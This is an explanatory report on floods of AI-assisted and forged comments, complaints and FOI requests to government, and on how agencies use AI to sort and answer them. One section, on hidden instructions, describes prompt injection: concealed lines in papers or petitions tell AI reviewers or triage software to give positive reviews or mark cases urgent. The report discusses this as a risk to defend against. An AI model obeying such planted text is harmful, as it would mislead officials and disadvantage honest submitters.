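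Using a false identity deceives the agency and can put a person on the public record as supporting something they oppose. Even one letter forged in a constituent's name can affect how a politician sees the district, and the letters from invented senders in Kreps and Kriner's experiment might have done so.

Sponsorship can mislead an official even if every sender exists and agrees with the message. A board member who gets 500 letters from homeowners may think their concern arose on its own, when a company with money at stake found the homeowners, told them about the rule and supplied the arguments. Paying to organise people is legal and common, and environmental groups do it. The harm comes from hiding the payer, because officials then can't judge whether the company described the rule fairly to the people it recruited. Critics of the Southern California campaign said that opponents of the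 rules had called them a ban on gas appliances, which they were not.

Conflating these features also makes it easier for a campaign to avoid the hardest question, which is whether the people named had agreed to send anything. When critics describe 20,000 emails as AI-generated, the company can deny using AI without addressing consent.

### A counter that anyone could inflate

Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that, until September 2026, anyone could increase the site's public comment count by hundreds of thousands without using AI, false names or many messages. A commenter who attached a file could indicate that it contained comments from more than one person or organisation and enter any number up to 999,999, which the site added to the count of comments received.

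Marcum and Haddad tested this on a proposal by the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land. The comment count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. They published the result in July 2026.

Journalists relied on this count when they reported 500,000 comments on a White House proposal to change the rules for federal grants. The site had published only 164,654. Agencies withhold some comments, so the published number may be a little low, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Opposition to the proposal was very large by normal standards, and the inflated figure made it look three times as large.

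The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026. Six days later it changed the description of the count to refer to the number of submissions received, including unpublished ones. Marcum and Haddad worked out the dates by comparing archived copies of the site's code. They do not know whether their article prompted the changes.

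The repair has a small drawback, because an organisation that uploads a petition with 10,000 signatures now adds only one to the count, which understates how many people took part. But the old form could not distinguish a real petition from an invented number.

GSA did not correct the old totals, so the land management docket that Marcum and Haddad inflated in their test still shows 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 published. They also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. In most cases the two counts were close. But a safety order for a single model of aircraft showed 656,575 comments received and four published, and a rule on how to pay copyright royalties showed 91,510 received and none published. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that someone inflated these figures, but they could think of no other explanation. Since both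 cases turned up in a random sample, there are probably more among the rules they did not check.

A gap between the number of comments received and the number published can also have an innocent explanation. The EPA received 121,798 comments on a recent proposal about which waters federal law protects, and had published 2,095. Of those, 47 were sample letters that each represented a mass campaign. Researchers using the old totals will have to check each docket for such letters before treating a large gap as suspicious.

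### Proposed changes to federal rulemaking

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that gives agencies nonbinding advice on procedure, recommended in 2021 that the General Services Administration give agencies a common tool for finding duplicate comments. It said agencies could publish one example of an identical comment instead of every copy, as long as they explained this. It also advised agencies to let people report comments that others had filed in their name and ask to have the comment or the name removed. If an agency relies on the content of such a comment, ACUS said, it should keep an anonymous version in the docket.

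ACUS returned to the subject on 26 October 2026 and asked the public for information on how agencies process comments. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read public comments as federal officials, published their figures partly to help people respond to this request. They warn that an agency can receive many comments but few that contain anything it could use to improve a rule.

A bill in Congress, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would make some of these practices compulsory. It would require agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would have to label mass comments, and could publish one sample with the number of copies received. Within a year, every agency would need a policy on how it publishes and considers mass and computer-generated comments. Congress's auditors would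 report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are, which nobody has reliably measured.

Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced the bill, and it was on the agenda of a House committee meeting on 22 July 2026. An earlier version lapsed at the end of the previous Congress.

The bill's main weakness is that checking whether a commenter is human does not establish who the commenter is. A person can pass the check and then enter a neighbour's name. The marketing firms in the net neutrality case employed plenty of people who could have done this, although a check would have made it much harder for the student to send 7.7 million comments. The bill also lacks ACUS's remedy for people whose names were misused, and it does not require organisers to reveal who paid.

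The check for human users could also exclude people with a legitimate reason to use AI. If a disabled person asks an assistant to fill in the form, the check may block the assistant even though the person has approved every word. Whether this happens would depend on guidance the White House budget office would have to write within 240 days.

Software may have trouble applying the bill's definition of a mass comment, which covers identical or "substantively identical" comments from an organised campaign. A program that compares meaning could group comments that AI had reworded, but it might also wrongly label comments as part of a campaign when their writers had reached the same view independently.

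The bill states that it does not affect how agencies consider mass comments. It has no such provision for computer-generated comments, which it defines as those whose substance comes mainly from software. An agency could therefore adopt a policy of giving less weight to comments that people wrote with an assistant. The agency's duty to answer significant points would limit this, but courts enforce that duty only when someone challenges the rule.

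Some agencies may act before Congress does. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a June 2026 Bloomberg report that several were considering systems to screen out comments that might be AI-generated. Such a system would filter comments by their wording, the least harmful of the four features, and would let through a forged letter written by a human.

### California's ban on AI impersonation

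California has gone further and made one form of false identity illegal. State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced the bill, SB 1159, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation, and cited the CiviClick campaign as a reason for it. No legislator voted against the bill at any stage, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor approved it on 30 September 2026.

The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person submitted information to a government agency. It also states that AI systems are not "persons" with a right to comment or request records under several state laws. People may still use AI for their own dealings with an agency if the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by one person.

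The exemption for people's own use was a late addition. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed an earlier version because officials might dismiss a real person as a machine. Oakland Privacy pointed out that Californians may speak at local meetings without giving their real names, so an agency that tried to verify who was human could invade their privacy. The amended law reduces the risk for someone who writes one letter with an assistant, but how it treats a campaigner who uses AI to send different comments to 50 councils is less clear, because nobody has defined ordinary participation.

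Agencies may look for AI using the free detection tools that another California law requires large AI companies to offer for their own output. According to the Assembly committee's description of that law, the tools check images, audio and video, so they would not help much with an email.

The ban might not have covered the campaign that inspired it, because it applies only to false representation by means of AI, and CiviClick says it used no AI. If that is true, someone who deliberately put a resident's name on an email without permission would not have broken this law, though they might have broken other laws against impersonation or fraud. A ban on knowingly filing any comment in another person's name without consent would cover the same harm without requiring prosecutors to prove which software wrote the text.

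## How agencies use AI to sort and answer what arrives

An agency that has dealt with false names and inflated counts still has to handle the genuine messages. Some public bodies now use AI to triage correspondence, sorting it by subject, urgency or merit before anyone makes a decision. In published British tests, AI matched officials' judgement about common points roughly as well as officials matched each other's. The tests provide less evidence about unusual points, which can matter more.

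### From the inbox to the reply

A complete triage system would have six steps, and a person's point can disappear at any of them.

| Step | What the software does | How a point can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Groups similar messages and shows staff one example | Someone adds a new fact to a campaign letter, but staff see only the standard version |
| Grouping by theme | Lists the main themes and labels each message with those it mentions | The point is not on the list, or the software overlooks it |
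| Labelling support or opposition | Marks each message as for, against or neutral | A writer supports a rule but asks for an exemption, and the label records only the support |
| Routing urgent cases | Moves some messages up the queue or to a specialist | A letter about a late payment mentions an eviction date only in its last line |
| Summarising | Condenses one message or thousands | The summary omits or changes a detail |
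| Drafting a reply | Writes an answer for an official to edit | The draft responds to the summary and misses what the letter asked |

If each of the six steps preserved a point 95% of the time and the errors were independent, the point would survive all six only 74% of the time. Errors in the list of themes are the most harmful because they affect everyone who raised the missing point, while a wrong label affects one person. An official can recover a lost point by reading the original message, but has little reason to do so if the summary looks complete.

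### Comment analysis in US agencies

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify each commenter as for, against or neutral on a proposed rule. The US Department of Transportation uses an AI agent to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment. A Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) describes both uses.

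These labels have limited legal value, because an agency has to answer significant points but does not have to count votes. A doctor might support a vaccination rule but explain that rural clinics cannot meet its deadline. "Support" is the correct label, but the agency still has to answer the objection to the deadline.

Labeling errors can also distort the count of responses for and against a proposal. In a British test, an AI tool agreed with a senior official about 85% of the time on which side a response took, according to DSIT's *Consult*, an official description of the tool from May 2025. Two human reviewers did about equally well. If 15% of labels were wrong and the errors were equally likely on both sides, a real split of 80 to 20 would appear as 71 to 29.

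### Britain's Consult tool

The tool in that test was Consult, which the British government's Incubator for AI built to analyse responses to public consultations. According to DSIT, Consult first adds background to the consultation question and labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing. It then looks for topics in batches of responses that share a label, merges similar topics and rewords them neutrally. Officials can edit the list of topics before an LLM assigns topics to every response and gives a reason for each choice.

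Consult, an AI tool that sorts consultation responses, has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, and the UK government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027. The largest savings are in reading time. For a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Those 22 hours amount to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can have checked only a small share of them. The team also read the responses from "stakeholders" in detail. If that meant organisations, as it usually does, water companies could count on a person reading their responses, unlike individual customers.

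The biggest published test used answers to a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed the themes that Consult had assigned to 87,738 answers. Individual reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers. When two people reviewed the same answers, their final themes were identical for 65%. The evaluation also reports an F1 score, which falls when the tool misses themes or adds wrong ones and is 1 when it matches the reviewer exactly. Consult scored 0.82 against a reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.71 against each other.

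This does not show that Consult is more reliable than a person, because every reviewer started from Consult's answers. Two people who correct copies of the same text will usually differ more from each other than either does from the original. If two reviewers each changed a random 27% of answers, they would both leave a given answer unchanged only 53% of the time. The reviewers also spent a median of only 19 seconds on each answer, and may have accepted some labels they would not have chosen themselves.

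Britain's Department for Transport tested this problem on its own tool. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) had two parts. In the "blind" part, researchers analysed the responses without seeing the tool's output. In the other, officials corrected what the tool had produced.

| Result for the transport tool | Researchers worked without it | Officials corrected its output |
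|---|---|---|
| Share of the humans' main themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Some of the difference may have other causes, since the two parts used different sets of responses and the developers improved the tool along the way, but scores from people who correct an AI's work probably overstate its performance. A blind score of 0.75 is still respectable, because on the questions where the Department for Transport could make the comparison, the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

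The blind test of theme assignment used a list of themes written by humans. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which LLMs had to both write the list and assign the themes. The best F1 score was only 0.45, because a model cannot assign a theme it failed to list. The department therefore has officials check the list against a random sample of responses, but lets them decide whether to check the tool's assignments.

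Officials also have to decide how a model should read the documents. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge University ran 63 United Nations texts through four methods and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. Turobov and Coyle regard the choice as a governance decision because it affects the evidence a government acts on.

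### Whether rare points survive

The Consult evaluation tested whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes. Themes moved by half a place on average, but the test excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. Each question had about 4,200 answers, so Consult could miss a point that 200 people made and the test result would not change.

Other figures from the same evaluation suggest that Consult misses themes more often than it assigns wrong ones. Reviewers added 19,047 themes to answers and removed 6,498. They also marked 4.5% of answers, or about 3,200, as making a point that was not on the list of themes. The Incubator for AI reasonably took this share as reassurance that the list omitted no common theme. The share was almost the same for people with and without a disability, at 4.4%.

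The transport tool looks separately for "golden insights", which are points that few people make but that matter for policy. It found 90% of the insights on the officials' final lists. But the officials read only a random sample of responses, so they would seldom have noticed an insight that the tool missed.

The old method misses rare points too. The department's guidance recommends building the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. If ten people out of 10,000 make a point, there is an 18% chance that it appears in a sample of 200, although staff might notice it later while reading the rest. For large consultations, staff sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses. Software that processes every response could therefore find more rare points than people do.

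AI may also miss some groups' points more often than others'. The Department for Transport found no systematic difference in its tool's accuracy between demographic groups, but it cites a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which LLMs' errors in labelling interviews differed with the interviewee's characteristics. The pattern varied across groups, topics and models, so a tool that passes a fairness test on one consultation may fail on another.

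Rare points matter most in US rulemaking, where a single comment can oblige an agency to respond. An agency could test its sorting software by adding 50 comments to an old docket, each with a different substantial objection, and counting how many reach the officials who write the rule. This count would be more informative than an average score, which depends mostly on common themes.

### Summaries, replies and advice

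Since April 2026, Britain's Home Office has used an LLM to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. According to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), the department checked 203 summaries and 45 (22%) failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so it is unclear how many of the failures could have affected a decision. Applicants can correct their interview record, but they cannot see the summary.

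AI also drafts replies to complaints. About 40 schools use a platform that logs and categorises complaints and has AI tools to help staff write responses, according to an article by the law firm Sharpe Pritchard in Local Government Lawyer. Having a person edit the draft is a useful safeguard only if that person rereads the complaint. In the Dispatch experiment on letters to legislators, people sent the AI's draft unchanged about a quarter of the time.

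The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman in England has an AI assistant that tells people how to complain and what the ombudsman can investigate. Local Government Lawyer does not describe it as sorting or judging complaints. Good advice could reduce the number of people who complain to the ombudsman before their council has had a chance to respond. But if the assistant wrongly tells someone that the ombudsman cannot help, that person may never file a complaint for staff to review.

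### One complaint in 36 styles

If software recommends the outcome of a complaint, people could get different results because of how they write. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (November 2026), Colin Priest of UNSW Sydney tested this using complaints about US financial companies. Two LLMs were told to rewrite each complaint in 36 styles while keeping every fact. The styles combined two ages, three types of area, two levels of education and three levels of social status. The main test used 72,000 versions of 1,000 complaints.

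Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy (such as correcting a record) and money. Two were LLMs, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The third, Jev, gives a probability for each option, and Priest set it to award money as often as the LLM it was compared with.

Versions of a complaint written like an older, college-educated or higher-status person did slightly better, while the type of area made no detectable difference. In the main test, no two groups differed by more than 0.5 percentage points in how often they received money. When Priest added 2,000 complaints from an earlier stage, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high and low social status. Because GPT-4o-mini seldom awarded money, this gap meant about 8% fewer awards for the low-status style.

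Individual results varied much more. In the table below, the last column follows from the two before it.

| System | Versions awarded money | Pairs of versions of one complaint with different money decisions | Chance that another version of a winning complaint gets no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4% | 3.3% or 2.6% | 19% or 11% |

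Decisions differed in only 2.6% to 6.3% of pairs, partly because most complaints won nothing in any style. Among the versions that won money from GPT-4o-mini, more than a fifth would have lost it if the complainant had used one of the other wordings.

For Jev, consistent effects of social style accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation between versions of the same complaint. Nearly half depended on which LLM rewrote the complaint, and most of the rest on the exact wording. Random noise and the order of the options accounted for another 12%.

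Some rewrites changed the facts despite the instructions. Two other LLMs checked a sample, and one flagged important changes in 3.3% of versions and the other in 11.7%. Leaving out the flagged versions barely reduced the disagreement, so changed facts were probably not the main cause.

All three systems responded strongly to changes in the facts. Priest had an LLM write two versions of each of 200 complaints, one adding a documented bank error and a financial loss, and the other saying that the customer was at fault or had agreed to the terms. The difference between each system's responses to the two versions was 49 to 387 times as large as its largest gap between social styles. This is reassuring, but the multiple is large partly because the factual change was so drastic, and it does not show how the systems would treat a smaller detail, such as the date of a phone call.

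### Rewriting every complaint in one style

Priest also tested a remedy. An LLM rewrote all 36 styled versions of 500 of the complaints into plain, neutral and polite prose in chronological order before the systems judged them. On a scale that combined all three outcomes, GPT-4o-mini's education gap shrank by 94% and its status gap by 87%. For money alone, the status gap fell only by about half, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points. Jev's small gaps for age and education reversed, so younger and less educated styles did better.

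Rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and taking the majority decision did not make individual decisions more stable. For GPT-4o-mini, disagreement about money fell only from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be due to chance. The method probably failed because each standard version was itself a new wording.

The systems remained about as sensitive to the facts as before, but the standard versions were less emotional, so a reader might miss signs of a complainant's distress. At least one of the two checking models also flagged an important factual change in 6.5% of the standard versions. Priest recommends using the standard version only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human review.

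A more promising use of rewording would be to identify uncertain cases. If different wordings of a complaint lead to different decisions, the office could send the complaint to a person. With GPT-4o-mini and all 36 styles, this would apply to about 15% of complaints.

The study has no correct answers to judge the decisions against, and it does not compare the LLMs with people, who may be just as inconsistent. In DSIT's early test of Consult, two officials agreed on only 62% of themes, and experiments by Shin and colleagues showed that better prose also influences human readers. The 36 styles were an LLM's imitations of social groups, and Priest did not test dialects or the writing of people who speak English as a second language. Both LLMs were small, older models by late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

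### AI-written text and hidden instructions

LLMs may favour text that LLMs wrote. In a 2025 paper in PNAS, Laurito and colleagues had models choose between items, such as products and academic papers, based on descriptions written by humans or LLMs. The models chose the items with LLM-written descriptions more often than people did. If triage software has the same preference, people who write without an assistant could lose out even if every official is impartial. An office could check for this preference by having an assistant reword a sample of human-written letters without changing the facts, then comparing how the software ranks the two versions.

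A sender can also try to manipulate the software with instructions that human readers can't see. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found academic papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. A petitioner could hide a line in an attachment instructing the software to mark a case as urgent or to describe an argument as widely shared.

Tools such as Consult are exposed to this risk because they place people's text in the same prompt as the model's instructions. The risk is greater when a model reads responses in batches to find themes, because a hidden instruction in one response could affect how it treats the others. Taking a majority vote across several models helps against random errors but may not stop a hidden instruction, since all the models would read it. Staff can reduce the risk by removing hidden text first and checking the list of themes against responses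 they have read themselves.

### The legal dispute over AI review of comments

US courts can overturn a rule if the agency did not engage in reasoned decision-making, which requires it to act reasonably and explain its action reasonably. Former federal officials told Bloomberg that using AI in rulemaking adds to the risk of losing in court. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, said in the same report that it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

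Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, argues that if an agency used AI to read comments, a court might require it to explain the tool's design, the prompts it used and how staff checked the output. Skerry draws an analogy with the existing requirement that agencies explain the mathematical models on which they base regulatory standards. Skerry works for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking.

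Another objection is that the law requires people to think about the comments. Aida argues that the duty to answer criticism improves rules because writing out a defence can reveal its weaknesses. An LLM prompted to "rebut and reject all critical comments" is more likely to comply than a junior official, who may come to doubt the rule while drafting the rebuttals.

Agencies can reply that senior officials have never read every comment. Staff already group similar letters, and contractors often do the first reading. Human readers also make mistakes. In DSIT's early test of Consult, reviewers skipped responses, put labels in the wrong place or misapplied the method in 29 of 1,200 cases. Some scholars also think that comments rarely change agencies' minds because agencies are already committed to a rule by the time they propose it. Aida accepts that this may be true but argues that AI would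 make it worse.

The reply is convincing for sorting comments but weaker for drafting answers. If software finds 200 distinct arguments in 300,000 comments, an official who then reads them and works out the answers may think harder about them than one who spends months removing duplicates by hand. If AI also writes the answers, the official can approve the rule without working through any of the objections.

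People challenging a rule in court would probably do best to find a significant comment that the agency failed to answer. Judges do not normally question officials about their private reasoning, and an unanswered objection is a defect whether a person or a model missed it. Challenging the use of AI itself is harder, because the public may not know about it. In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network sued the US Department of Education for information about its use of AI in rulemaking. The group says the department appears to have used AI to review and answer comments. Aida proposes that agencies disclose when they use AI for this, and perhaps which models and prompts they use.

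British law raises a similar question, because courts expect public bodies to consider consultation responses conscientiously. In 2025, DSIT acknowledged legal concerns about using AI while still ensuring that officials read and consider all responses appropriately. The UK government has promised that officials will always review Consult's themes and how it sorts responses into them. Officials could keep that promise by reviewing a sample of the sorting, without anyone reading most of the responses in full.

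### When AI writes and AI reads

Suppose a tenant tells an assistant that her heating has been broken for six weeks, that she reported it twice and that her baby has been in hospital. The assistant turns this into an 800-word letter with legal arguments, and the council's software reduces the letter to three lines. If the summary keeps all three facts, both sides have saved time and the tenant has lost little. But if the summary is only "complaint about repairs, cites housing law", the most urgent fact, that her baby has been in hospital, has been lost because the letter was so long.

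Officials may also learn less from the letters. Someone who reads a hundred letters about a benefit can notice a problem that nobody asked about, such as a form that confuses people with poor eyesight. Software can find such problems too, across far more letters, but an official who sees only a label does not get the detail needed to fix the form.

Aida warns that the procedure for proposed rules could become a "total pretense" in which machines exchange text without real human involvement. She adds that easier compliance would weaken the case for reforming the procedure, because agencies could no longer argue that it takes too much staff time.

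Two conversions also make mistakes harder to trace. If an office refuses a claim because of a wrong date, the error may have come from the claimant's assistant or from the office's summary. The claimant can find out only if the office keeps the original letter and lets them see the summary. The Home Office does not let asylum applicants see its summaries.

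## How institutions restrict or widen access in response

An office facing a surge of letters can use sorting software to get through more of them, make letters harder to send, or remove people's reasons for writing. Schmitz and colleagues divide the possible responses into suppressing demand and adding capacity. Governments had explicitly responded in 56% of the study's 84 cases, usually with a small step such as advice on using AI. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction such as fees or access limits in 14, and redesigned part of the service in 13.

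### Why restrictions come first

Governments need little preparation to make it harder for people to submit petitions, complaints and appeals. A government that already takes payments can raise a fee, and one that runs a website can block some visitors. Japanese officials blocked people by IP address during a consultation on national energy plans. In the Netherlands, a narrow reform stopped middlemen from collecting fees on some objections to property valuations.

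Adding capacity takes longer than adding friction because new staff need a budget and training. A redesign may require several agencies to agree on data formats and a legislature to change the law, which can take years. All 13 redesigns in the dataset were minor, such as a South Korean service that checks whether case numbers are genuine. Once a surge is under way, friction may be the only measure that works in time, even for officials who would rather widen access.

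Governments can also suppress demand by reducing what people stand to gain, for example by narrowing eligibility or fining people whose applications fail. An AI assistant cannot get round a smaller entitlement. But legislators must normally approve such changes, which also hurt people who would have applied without AI.

Friction mostly deters people who are poor, vulnerable or unused to digital services, according to Schmitz and colleagues. It also burdens a first-time filer more than a business that files in bulk. If a new procedure takes an hour to learn, a claimant spends that hour on one case, while a firm with 10,000 clients spends it once for all of them. Some forms of friction may stop working as AI improves. For instance, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots no longer do so reliably.

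Most measures that make submitting harder reduce the number of submissions but not their length. In 34 of the 84 cases, requests had become more complex without becoming more numerous, so a fee or a limit on requests would not have addressed the problem. The table compares common measures by their effect on the number and length of submissions, and by the burden they put on a person with one honest case.

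| Measure | Fewer submissions? | Shorter submissions? | Burden on a person with one honest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for each submission | Yes | No | High for people with little money |
| Limit on submissions per person | Yes, from heavy users | No | None, apart from proving who they are |
| Identity check | Yes, from bots and false names | No | Low for most, high for people without a phone or documents |
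| In-person appointment | Yes | Only if the interview replaces a letter | High for people who are ill, caring for someone or far away |
| Word limit or structured form | Few | Yes | Low, unless the case is complicated |
| More staff | No | No | None |
| AI sorting and drafting | No | No, but staff spend less time on each | None when filing, but the software may miss their point |

A limit per person does the least harm to people with one case. Two people sent Scotland's information commissioner 120 appeals, and a limit of ten each would have stopped 100 of them. An office can enforce such a limit only if it knows who is writing, which is one reason Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems. These systems can make false applications harder, and they can also make honest ones easier by filling in details that the government already holds.

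### The surge in credit reporting complaints

The largest test of these measures is under way at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that forwards complaints to financial companies. Most of the complaints it receives concern credit reports, the records of debts and payments that lenders and some landlords and employers use to judge applicants. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion dominate the credit reporting business. The CFPB received more than 150,000 credit reporting complaints in 2019 and more than 5 million in 2025.

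These figures overstate the number of people complaining, since one online form can produce complaints about up to four companies. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), about 5.1 million of the 2025 complaints named one of the three big credit bureaus. If every form had named all three, those complaints would have come from only 1.7 million forms. But the form has worked this way since 2017, so this alone does not explain the growth.

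The CFPB gives four causes: credit repair firms, social media influencers who tell followers to complain, AI tools that act for consumers, and new businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information. Credit repair firms charge customers to get negative entries removed from their credit records. Some of those entries are wrong, but others are real debts that the firms hope the credit bureau will delete to save trouble.

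AI cannot have started the surge, because total complaints to the CFPB rose from 352,400 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They roughly doubled in 2024 and again in 2025, so AI may have added to the later growth. But between 2019 and 2025, credit reporting complaints rose almost fortyfold, while all other complaints roughly quadrupled. An assistant can write a complaint about a mortgage as easily as one about a credit report, so something particular to credit reporting must explain most of that difference. Credit repair and errors in the records are obvious candidates.

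Nobody has published a count of complaints from credit repair firms. The nearest figures come from the companies that receive the complaints, which can return any they consider improper. In 2025 they returned 469,800 for suspected fraud and 63,200 for involving an unauthorised third party, together about 9% of those the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwarded. One credit bureau, which the CFPB does not name, made more than 90% of the fraud returns. It probably suspected fraud more readily than the other bureaus did, since people often complain about several bureaus at once.

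Companies closed 40% of credit reporting complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a correction, though some of that relief was undeserved. The true share of abusive complaints could be well above or below 9%.

### New steps for everyone who complains

On 4 February 2026 the CFPB added warnings to its complaint form telling people not to submit a credit reporting complaint unless they have already disputed the error with the credit bureau. People must also agree to statements about their eligibility. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which campaigned against the change with other consumer groups, the notices appear even to someone complaining about a mortgage. The groups said the CFPB acted without formal notice, days after inviting public views on the complaint system and weeks after the industry had asked for fewer complaints.

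The CFPB made more changes in June. People who create an online account must now verify both an email address and a mobile phone number, and anyone who complains on another person's behalf must say so. The agency also plans to check postal addresses and is considering letting companies return complaints from users who appear to be abusing the process. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, pointed out that the agency had not explained how it would identify abuse, and that abuse might be hard to tell from legitimate high-volume advocacy.

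None of these steps makes complaints shorter. Verifying a phone number makes it harder for one operator to open thousands of accounts, and takes most people a minute or two. But it can exclude someone without a mobile phone, and it won't stop a credit repair firm whose client reads it the verification code. The warnings are worse targeted, because a firm that files every day will soon learn to ignore them, while a person with one error to report may take them as a reason to give up.

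The address check should do little harm if it only confirms that an address exists. But if it compared the address with the person's credit record, it could block people whose record shows the wrong address, which is one of the errors people complain about.

### Who decides whether a person has already disputed an error

Requiring people to go to the credit bureau first has a reasonable basis. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer can dispute an entry directly with the bureau, which must then investigate. The CFPB says some people use its complaint form to bypass this process. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center replied that the law that created the CFPB does not require people to contact the bureau first. In her view, a direct dispute gives consumers certain extra rights, but they may choose where to complain.

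In principle the requirement should affect few people, since about 90% of those who complain about the three bureaus say they have already disputed the problem. But the bureaus confirm these disputes at very different rates. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. In nearly every month, Experian confirmed one at least as often as consumers reported one. Consumers are unlikely to be more truthful about Experian than about TransUnion, so the bureaus probably record disputes differently.

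This difference would matter a great deal if the CFPB let bureaus return complaints from people who had not disputed the problem with them first, which it is considering. In 1,000 complaints about TransUnion, about 900 people would say they had already disputed the problem, and TransUnion would confirm about 300 of those disputes. If the CFPB let TransUnion rely on its own records, the company could return about 700 complaints, including about 600 from people who say they had disputed first. The CFPB is asking the bureaus what information would help them find earlier disputes. If every dispute had a reference number, consumers could enter it on the complaint form, which would settle most cases.

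Going to the bureau first also takes time. A bureau usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute. By mid-2025, all three bureaus were taking more than 50 days on average to answer a complaint, so a dispute followed by a complaint could take almost three months. Someone who has found a flat or applied for a mortgage may not be able to wait that long.

The CFPB argues that abuse delays legitimate complaints. The agency itself caused little delay in 2025, forwarding 97% of complaints within a day. The long waits were at the credit bureaus, where fewer abusive complaints might help. In June the CFPB also redefined its backlog to include only complaints that have waited more than 30 days, which reduces the reported backlog but doesn't shorten anyone's wait.

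### What happened to valid complaints

There appear to be no published figures on how many valid complaints the new steps have deterred. SAN's *Gutted Consumer Financial Protection Bureau leaves some without credit help* reports that complaints about TransUnion and Experian now end in relief far less often, and links this to staff cuts and closed enforcement cases at the CFPB. But the number of Experian complaints ending in relief was already falling by mid-2025, before the agency added the warnings, so the fall is not evidence that the warnings did harm. It does mean that people who get through the new steps may gain less from complaining.

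If the steps mainly deterred abuse, the share of remaining complaints that end in relief should rise. Two other changes will make this hard to check. The CFPB has given companies new instructions on when to record "non-monetary relief", so that share may change because companies label their responses differently. In August 2026 the CFPB also stopped publishing the text of complaints.

The agency justified this by saying that the texts are unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative. That is a fair objection to using them to estimate how common a problem is. But according to Jacobs (2026), *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, a reporter's account of working with the database, journalists and regulators used the texts to spot problems, which does not require a representative sample. Consumer groups quoted in the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes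 Consumer Reports from Public Database* expect that hiding the details will let problems grow. Liang and colleagues and Shin and colleagues used the texts to estimate how many people use AI to complain. Outsiders can no longer repeat that work on new complaints, so they can't test the CFPB's claim that AI tools are adding to the surge.

The agency could have learned much more by showing the warnings to a random half of visitors at first. Comparing the two halves would have shown how many people gave up because of the warnings, and whether they had weaker cases than those who went on.

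### Advice instead of new rules

On 6 May 2026, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) responded to AI-written freedom of information (FOI) requests by publishing guidance for public bodies on how existing law applies to such requests. ICO manager Deborah Clark said the guidance "does not change the law or create new requirements" (*New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*, 2026).

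The ICO treats AI as another technology people use to write requests, like social media. Officers should ask promptly about unclear requests and help people narrow expensive ones. They may also politely point out that AI seems to have complicated the request or misstated the law. They can still refuse a request as vexatious, for example if someone uses AI to keep reopening a closed matter or sends requests only to disrupt the body's work.

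Public bodies can also use the ICO's model wording on their websites to ask people who use AI to check that their request is short, clear, factually correct, suitable in tone and limited to what they need. The Northern Ireland Policing Board's *Using AI to help draft information requests* (2026) follows this wording closely. In July the ICO added advice for requesters themselves. This was welcomed by mySociety, which wants contact with government to be easy but also sees the added burden on authorities.

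Agreeing a narrower request with the requester deals with long requests better than a fee would. An officer who spends 15 minutes doing this saves time if it removes even an hour of searching. An honest requester only has to answer a question or two, although the 20-day deadline may start again. This does little to help with large numbers of requests, because officers have to discuss each unclear one separately. To reduce the number of requests, the ICO suggests publishing records that people often ask for and using AI to point people to relevant information before they send a request.

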